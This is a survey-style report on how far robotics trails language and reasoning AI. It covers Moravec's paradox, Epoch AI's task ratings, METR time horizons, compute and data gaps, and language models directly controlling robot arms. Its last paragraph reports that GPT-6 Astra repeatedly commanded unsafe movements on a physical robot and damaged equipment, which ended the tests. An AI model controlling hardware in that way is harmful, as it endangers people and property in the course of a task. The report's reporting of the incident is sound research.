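# How far robotics lags behind language and reasoning AI

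## Moravec's paradox and what robots can do in 2026

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess or mathematics, are often easier for machines than perception and movement. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. The contrast is starker today, when AI systems prove hard theorems and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, while robots still struggle to clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

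Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, traced the observation to a shock in the early 1970s. Programs could already prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. Then research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, and even the best of these robots needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a tabletop. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

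Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals' survival depended on how well they saw and moved, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but they didn't notice because until recently they had no competitors. By comparing the retina's nerve circuits with computer-vision programs that do similar work, Moravec estimated that matching one retina takes a billion calculations per second and matching a whole brain takes ten trillion. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

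Slow hardware is a poor explanation for why robotics still lags. Moravec forecast general-purpose robots for about 2000 to 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. The necessary computing power is now available, but general-purpose robots that can cook such meals have not arrived.

### The modern argument and the case against it

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a version of the evolutionary argument that does not depend on slow hardware. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Thirty years of life is about a billion seconds, so a brain's training takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems are already trained with at least that much computation and far more data.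 Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks where people still outperform these systems.

Evolution supplied those algorithms through genes, which can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. The genome is too small to specify each connection. Erdil puts it at about 400 megabytes, while the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would fill about 100 terabytes at one byte each. Natural selection improves such designs slowly, so Erdil expects the best ones for skills that are both very old and decisive for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old too, but a good communicator gains little among animals that are bad at it, so selection on it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Human reasoning is too recent for selection to have improved it much.

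This also explains why the paradox surprises people. Heavy selection leaves little variation in an ability, and people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than ordinary ones. Almost everybody can pick up a cup, so it seems easy. Erdil derives a forecasting rule from this. At equal training time, the wider the gap between the median person and the best, the sooner machines should take over the task. His early candidates included the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and art that needs no manual skill. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. Two years on, that order looks right, though the forecast was fairly safe because language models could already write code in December 2024. Erdil calls the picture speculative.

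The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. He argues that researchers look at only two corners of that graph: tasks like soccer, which are easy for people and hard for machines, and tasks like searching the web, which are hard for people and easy for machines. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, attract little attention, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script. Anyone who looks only at the first two groups will see a strong negative correlation, whatever the full range of tasks would show. The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*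 takes a similar view, that human and machine difficulty are poorly correlated rather than opposite.

Narayanan also gives a counterexample. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) sharply improved object recognition around 2012, after which people stopped citing vision as an example. Erdil can explain this case because he allows plentiful data to make up for worse algorithms. But this makes his theory harder to refute, since he does not say how much data it takes to offset a few hundred million years of natural selection.

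The selection problem rules out the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that, among the things people do for a living, manual work is proving harder to automate than desk work. A fair test of even that claim would have to choose tasks before anyone knew which were easy for machines, perhaps at random from a register of what workers do in their jobs. It would also have to fix a measure of human difficulty in advance, such as hours of practice to reach competence, and allow for the engineering effort spent on each task, since some tasks look hard for AI only because few people have tried to automate them.

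### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how well robots could do fourteen concrete tasks in February 2026. They chose the tasks for economic relevance, for skills that might carry over to other work, and for having enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. The sample is therefore not random, and the last criterion excludes anything nobody has tried. The ratings can't settle the dispute over Moravec's paradox, but they are a much better guide to the state of robotics than the paradox itself.

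*Manipulation* means grasping, moving and assembling objects with a robot arm or hand. *Locomotion* is the movement of a robot's own body, and *navigation* is finding a way through a place. Most of the manipulation results come from *robot foundation models*, which engineers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robot tasks. One common type is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot arm motions. Some companies instead start from models that generate video, from huge simulations, or from large collections of real robot recordings.

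Many of the recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges for robots explained that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. A person can also teleoperate a robot to do the job itself, so a video of a robot at work proves little unless its makers say who was in control. *Transfer* means success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data.

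Rivière and Denain counted only autonomous performance, and for each task they judged whichever robot did it best. The ratings therefore describe the best of many specialised machines, and no single robot comes close to the whole list. They used five levels:

- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- *Significant limits in lab*: individual skills work, under severe constraints.
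- *Validated in lab*: most of the required abilities work with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world within a limited area or scope.
- *Production deployment*: robots do it commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
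| Maneuver underwater | Production | Several vehicles in commercial use |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Paying customers, small zones |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Airport wheelchairs, hospital robots |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% in a one-hour uncut video, about 4× slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
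| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Works on exposed ports only |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits | 3–5× slower than people, no transfer |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, water on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does all three parts |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
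| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot has made a salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person still drives the screws |

Warehouse picking is an example of production-level manipulation. It requires more than 99% reliability across items as different as a cardboard box and a bag of potato chips. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage and stows them at close to human speed per operation, and calls a person when it cannot handle something. It works in a zone without people and has very little range of movement. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Rivière and Denain estimate that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and possibly 99.9%. Their estimate is based on interviews with roboticists, and no published count supports it.

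How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the garment. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person on towels, at least ten times as long on jeans, and around twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt. A DYNA Robotics robot worked through more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success, at about 60% of human speed. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. But identical towels are much easier to fold than a family's mixed laundry, and Rivière and Denain rated the task "validated in lab" because no robot was yet folding the full range of clothes commercially.

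No robot has attempted the whole task of assembling furniture, so there is no success rate to report. Rivière and Denain define success as building an IKEA dressing table that the robot had not trained on, in no more than four times the average person's time. The nearest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that holds planks in position while a human drives all the screws. It handles only one type of plank, and the last plank has purpose-built handles.

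### Navigation, manipulation and transfer

All three navigation tasks rank at pilot deployment or above, while only one of the eleven manipulation tasks, warehouse picking, ranks above the lab. Rivière and Denain attribute this mostly to navigation's greater tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require a robot to manage contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars without a pilot steering it from Earth, because signals take too long to arrive, but no robot had shown that it could tie up a rubbish bag.

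Rivière and Denain rated navigation somewhat generously. They marked kitchen cleaning down because no single robot combines its parts, but they gave transporting a person through a building a pilot rating even though no single system does all of that either. They also inferred the reliability of underwater vehicles from years of commercial use because there were no published figures. Stricter ratings would probably not change the order, since robots carry travellers at Narita Airport and deliver meals to paying customers in several cities.

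How far robotics lags behind other AI depends on the task. In 1988, Moravec listed perception and mobility as hard for machines, but machines can now do much of both. Skilled work with the hands has remained hard the longest, and even there, warehouse robots are in commercial service while furniture-building robots barely exist. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that humanoid robots fail about 88% of household tasks. An average like that doesn't show that folding towels is nearly routine for robots while cooking dinner is not.

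According to Epoch, manipulation tasks differ mainly in how far a robot's skills must transfer to new settings. Warehouse operators can arrange the space around a robot and keep it that way, but a home changes whenever someone buys new pans or moves the sofa, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time. Most demonstrations show a robot tuned to one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, could unlock a door with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on that lock. A skill that doesn't transfer is of little use, because a purpose-built machine would do the same fixed job better.

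Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours make up for the slowness only at the fast end of that range. A robot that takes three times as long as a person does nearly seven hours of human work in that time, and one that takes ten times as long does two. Speed matters less in a home, because the owner can be out while the robot works.

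### Changes since February

The laundry rating is now the most outdated. In July the US startup Sunday tested its home robot, Memo, on folding clothes in homes new to it. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 778 successes in 785 attempts, or 99.1%, with a median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. The test excluded socks and underwear. The company ran and graded the test itself, as is usual in this field, but it fixed the scoring rules beforehand and published the videos. Outside checks are scarce partly because of their price. The newsletter essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes individual robot evaluations as extremely expensive.

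Sunday also measured transfer directly by giving the model the same final training after different amounts of pretraining, with 50 trials for each success rate. With no pretraining, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in the settings where it had trained and 14% of the time in unfamiliar ones. With 12% of the pretraining data, it succeeded 100% and 90% of the time, and with all of the data, 100% in both. A demonstration filmed in the company's own rooms would have looked almost the same regardless of the amount of pretraining.

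In the autumn Memo went into 20 homes from the company's waiting list. A Chinese news report on the trial, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), gives the company's totals: 121 folding sessions and 1,860 garments over several weeks, with no extra training for any home and no teleoperation for 99.8% of the working time. At July's average pace that many garments would take about 72 hours, so people would have been in control for less than nine minutes. The teleoperation figure doesn't measure how well the clothes were folded, and the households were volunteers keen to have a robot. Still, a trial in 20 homes fits Epoch's definition of a pilot, one level above the February rating.

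Commercial laundries have made less progress. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the French startup Gobano Robotics claims a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift of towel folding, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. That is only slightly better than DYNA's napkin run. DeGeurin also notes that a person in a VR headset still controls Neo, a home robot from 1X, during some chores.

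News about the other household tasks is mostly about products. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July for Isaac 1, a $7,999 robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). The preorders don't show that the robot can tidy a bedroom reliably. The makers of another robot, Taku, say it can chop vegetables, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). Chopping is one of the steps that people did for the cooking robots in Epoch's review, but Epoch's task requires a robot to make whole meals and learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

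Companies had practical reasons to start with laundry. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, cites the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who points out that dropping a shirt usually does no damage. The robot can also stay in one place while people bring the clothes to it. Cleaning a kitchen requires carrying breakable things between the sink, dishwasher and cupboards.

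## Measuring the gap by task length, training compute and data

Epoch's ratings rank robot tasks, but they don't measure how far robots lag behind the AI systems that write software. Measuring that gap requires a common unit, and researchers have tried the length of task a machine can finish, the computation used to train it, and the amount of data it learned from. Each yields a ratio, but converting that ratio into years requires further assumptions.

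### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures language models by their *time horizon*: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

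P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with that slope succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 65% of tasks half as long. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and the model usually works several times faster than that.

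In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to other kinds of work. It used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and METR ran no new experiments. It added a term to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

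Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for on-screen computer use, in which a model uses websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The lag in time is the number of doublings in that ratio multiplied by the doubling time. A 50-fold ratio is log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. At four months each, the lag is about 23 months, which matches METR's statement that computer use was about two years behind. The lag would be 11 months if the doubling time were two months, and 34 months if it were six.

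Computer use involves no robot, so those two years don't measure the lag in robotics. But it does have a similar weakness. More than 75% of the failures sampled in the paper on OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had written a detailed and correct plan.

The calculation also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the doublings in a 50-fold gap between 2 and 100 minutes fall in that easier range. Nobody has shown that computer use has the same easier range, but if it does, it could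 catch up sooner than the calculation implies.

#### Self-driving

Self-driving is the closest domain to robotics for which METR reported a trend, though it involves navigation rather than manipulation. METR used crowdsourced data on how far Teslas travel before the driver takes over, and converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is one half when t = k × ln 2, so the 50% time horizon is about 69% of the average time between takeovers.

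Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year, while the software horizon doubled every four months, or three times a year. The ratio of the software horizon to Tesla's therefore grew by a factor of 2^(3 − 0.6), or about 5.3, each year. At software's slower long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the ratio would still more than double each year.

A single lag in years means little when growth rates differ this much. Software grows 50-fold in about two years, so a technology that trails it by that factor is where software was about two years ago. At Tesla's growth rate, that technology would need more than nine years to reach software's present level, and software would have advanced further by then.

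The larger problem is that Tesla probably wasn't the leader. In the other domains, METR kept only models that beat every earlier one, but for self-driving it had no usable data from Waymo, which it believed was far ahead. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. If that claim is taken at face value, even 1,000 miles at the city speed METR used is 33 hours of driving. That gives a horizon of about 23 hours, longer than METR measured for any language model in 2025. METR thought it unclear how to interpret the claim. But self-driving could appear to trail software or to have led it for years, depending on which company is measured, so the Tesla trend can't represent self-driving, let alone robotics.

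The length of a drive measures how rarely a self-driving system fails more than how complicated a job it can do. A long drive is one continuous job, but much of it repeats the same short manoeuvres. METR's guidance on software tasks similarly counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

#### Robot arms

METR's study included one manipulation benchmark, RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR had no timings of people doing these tasks, so it assumed that a person would take as long as the demonstrations supplied with the 18 tasks. This assumption is weak because Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people. If the demonstrations run at robot speed, they overstate the human times and therefore the horizon. METR drew no conclusion from RLBench in its discussion of the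 results, and listed the benchmark's task-by-task scores among the data it still wanted.

Better timings might not make the time horizon a useful measure for robotics. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR dropped video understanding because it failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes, and its accuracy fell only to 67.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Manipulation may well fail the test too. Picking an item from a warehouse shelf and tying a rubbish bag both take a person seconds, but robots already do the first commercially, while none had managed the second when Epoch rated it. The time horizon measures difficulty by human effort, which is a poor guide to machine difficulty if Moravec was right.

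Nobody seems to have published a robot horizon in human minutes since. The nearest substitute is *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark that measures a task's length by its number of subgoals. Robot models that did well on a single subgoal did much worse as the number grew. Adding a second model to break the instruction into steps roughly tripled success on the longer tasks. The planning was usually accurate, but robots often failed even when the researchers gave them the correct steps. In a smaller test on two kinds of physical arm, with one to five subgoals, the systems ranked in the same order as in simulation. These results are good evidence that longer tasks are harder for robots, but they can't be converted into a gap in years, because a subgoal has no fixed duration and software has no matching scale.

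#### The software side in 2026

Language models, meanwhile, have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, seven times the 100 minutes typical of the July 2025 study. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has few tasks that long. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

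The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These errors are tolerable when measuring a lag, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

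A more serious objection is that benchmarks overstate what software can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style projections with figures OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the projected horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts the real-work horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the discrepancy may be an artefact, because the projection comes from a general capability index rather than from METR's tests. It still matters for robotics, because people judge robots by whether they can do the job in an actual kitchen or warehouse. Comparing them with software tested on tidy, automatically scored tasks will exaggerate the gap.

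Measuring time horizons at a 50% success rate also exaggerates the gap, since a warehouse robot has to succeed more than 99% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the logistic model implies that a 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than a 50% one, which would reduce 12 hours to less than four minutes. This is an extrapolation from the formula, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. A 50% success rate can still be useful in programming, where a programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the model again, but a dishwasher-loading robot that broke a plate every other time would be unacceptable.

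### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the leading manipulation models used about 1% as much training compute as the leading AI models in other fields. To estimate this gap, it collected 26 models that had performed a manipulation task on a real robot and whose training compute it could estimate. It fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest at their release, did the same for frontier AI models, and divided one trend by the other.

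Training compute in both fields was growing by roughly 4.5 to 5 times a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap amounts to a lag of about three years, because compute grows 91-fold to 125-fold in three years. The dates of actual models agree fairly well. Epoch's robot trend had reached 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2025, about three years and four months after Google's language model PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10^24 in April 2022.

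The estimate is imprecise, though. The upper edge of the 90% interval for the robot trend is about five times the central estimate, and using it with nothing else changed would shrink the gap to about 19-fold, or two years. Comparing individual models gives much larger gaps. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, was trained with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of what xAI used for its language model Grok 4 that July. A frontier system last used that little training compute in mid-2020.

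Epoch's accounting rule has a large effect on these numbers. If a model's parameters influence what the robot does, Epoch counts all the computation used to train them, including earlier training on text and images, because that training improves the robot's perception and planning. Robot-specific training uses far less computation. Among ten models that Epoch examined more closely, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used the most for this training, about 10^23 FLOP out of a total of 5.8 × 10^23.

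Epoch calls PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a major outlier. It used the PaLM language model as one component without training it further, so its compute total includes all 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train PaLM. Three years later, no manipulation model in the dataset had exceeded that total, although the trend line rises steeply throughout the period. Epoch left out many systems whose compute it couldn't estimate, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

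Counting the training compute of every parameter that affects the robot can make the gap disappear. When a general-purpose language model controls a robot arm directly, all of its parameters count, so the robot's training compute equals the language model's, even if the arm can't reliably hold a cup. Total compute was a reasonable measure while robot models were separate and small, but it is not very informative for systems that use an entire frontier model.

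Epoch suggests that labs used less computation to train robotics models because they lacked enough robot data to make more worthwhile, with hardware constraints perhaps contributing. It did not conclude that robotics needed three more years of bigger computers, since many of the best manipulation models come from labs that also train far larger language models. Those labs could have used more computation for robots but chose not to. Epoch based its explanation on correspondence with roboticists and on public commentary, including a 2024 conference talk that compared a leading public robot dataset with the much larger training set of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The argument is persuasive but indirect, and labs might also hold back because they expect less revenue from robots.

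If Epoch is right, the compute gap could close very quickly, because a lab that got the data could train a robot model 100 times larger in a single run, without waiting for three years of gradual growth. The 1% figure is also sixteen months old. Epoch's search in July 2025 found no convincing evidence of larger robot runs than those it listed, but frontier compute would have risen more than eightfold since then if it grew fivefold a year, and one large robot run could have changed the ratio just as much.

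### Robot data

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. As a rough check, someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read 13 trillion words in that time, a plausible size for such a training set.

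Robots need recordings that pair video with the commands sent to the motors, and the internet doesn't contain them. Goldberg estimated that the largest dataset collected by teleoperation held about one year of recordings, gathered by many people and robots in under a year. At one year of data per year, matching the amount used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

That date holds only if the collection rate never rises. Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). But many operators can work at once. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which 100,000 operators working 2,000 hours a year would record in a little over four years. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, excluding the cost of the robots.

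Other sources might make it unnecessary. In *The One Nine Thesis*, the blogger Rintamaki dismisses a "data sweatshop" approach as doomed and lists alternatives that developers can pursue together, including simulation, internet video, video filmed from a worker's own viewpoint and recordings from robots already in use. Goldberg had considered most of these and was sceptical of two:

- *Simulation* works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Manipulation depends on friction, tiny deformations and shifting points of contact, which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
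- *Human video* is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube alone. But it is flat, and software cannot yet recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from it.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already doing commercial work. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional methods, such as motion planning, to make a robot reliable enough to sell for one job. The robot would then record data as it worked, and its makers would use the data to teach it related skills. Ambi's machines had collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but large fleets would collect data much faster. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record more than 800 years of data annually, and a million would record 100,000 years of data in about six weeks.

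Ambi's figures also show a problem with measuring data in hours. Its 22 years of data cover 100 million parcels at about seven seconds each. That is 22 times the size of Goldberg's largest teleoperation dataset, but it probably teaches a robot much less about cooking. Goldberg stresses that general-purpose robots need variety in tasks, objects and surroundings. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels aren't equivalent either, and nobody has established how to convert one to the other.

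It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg told The Robot Report that robots would need more, because physical skills are more complex. But many robot models start from a vision-language model, so they already benefit from the 100,000 years of text and images. People learn to use their hands in a few years, though evolution gives them the head start that Erdil describes. Sunday's folding robot coped well with unfamiliar settings after a fraction of its pretraining, so a single skill may need far less than all the available data.

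Converting a data ratio into a delay therefore requires knowing how fast useful robot data will accumulate and how much is enough, and nobody knows either. Suppose the supply starts at one year's worth of data. If robots need the full 100,000 years' worth and the supply doubles annually, reaching that amount will take about 17 years. If 1,000 years' worth is enough and the supply grows tenfold annually, it will take three.

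## Robot models and language models that control robots directly

The data shortage matters most for specialised robot foundation models. In 2026 several groups tried direct control instead, in which a general-purpose language model chooses the robot's movements with no trained robot model in between. Direct control requires no robot recordings, and within a few months it went from almost complete failure to the top of a simulated benchmark, though it remains slow and clumsy.

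### Specialised robot models

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) is an unusually careful test of whether broad pretraining helps robots. The team pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted them to individual tasks, and compared them with models trained from scratch on one task each. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

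Pretraining mainly reduced the amount of data needed. The pretrained models matched the single-task models on five complex simulated tasks that were new to them, using less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a single-task model did with all of them. Pretraining also helped more when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks, the pretrained models were significantly better on three under familiar conditions and on ten under altered ones. The absolute success rates mean little because the team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success.

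Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a test on tasks the company hadn't chosen. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed 15 household challenges, such as turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence adapted its π0.6 model to them, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks, and completed 11. The average success rate was 52%. An ordinary vision-language model, pretrained on text and images but not on robot data, never succeeded, even with the same task training.

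Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, but the company needed about three months. However, he told Scientific American that the robot might still fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, tried to measure that relationship. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the training compute, and fitted a curve to each experiment. For data the curve is:

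error rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the number of demonstrations, A is a constant and E is the error that more data won't remove. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Its median was 0.217, so halving the removable error takes 2^(1/0.217), or about 24 times as much data. The mean exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robot had trained on, where halving the removable error takes about 6 times as much data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, where it takes nearly 90 times as much.

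These averages are rough because many of the experiments had only a few data points, typically spanning a tenfold range, and all the evidence on compute came from a single paper. Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robotics improves faster with scale than language does, but they compare robots' failure rates with language models' prediction loss, which is a different quantity.

Individual skills can improve faster with more data than the average exponent of 0.155 predicts. When Sunday gave its laundry robot about eight times as much pretraining data, failures in unfamiliar settings fell from 10% to zero in the company's test, whereas that exponent would have cut them only to about 7%. Rivière and Denain found that Physical Intelligence's models could also fold laundry and tidy up in unseen homes, but that transfer was essentially untested for the other household tasks.

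### Direct control

Direct control by language models worked badly as recently as July. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the language model received camera images and force readings and chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its trials, and many models completed none.

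Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

The language models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a trained vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. Yet every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, for example, overrode too many good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, the strongest language models helped it succeed in some trials, but each model had only 36 trials.

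Two months later, a language model took first place on RoboDojo, a public benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5% success over 2,100 trials. The best of the 40 trained robot models with published results, DM0.5, scored 19.3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same interface as Astra.

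| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra leads because of the open-ended tasks, and without them DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The differences are larger on individual tasks. Astra arranged objects to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while the best trained model managed 5%. Astra built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best trained model. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a small advantage by providing a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained models didn't receive.

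Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on a physical robot after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some of these movements damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt.

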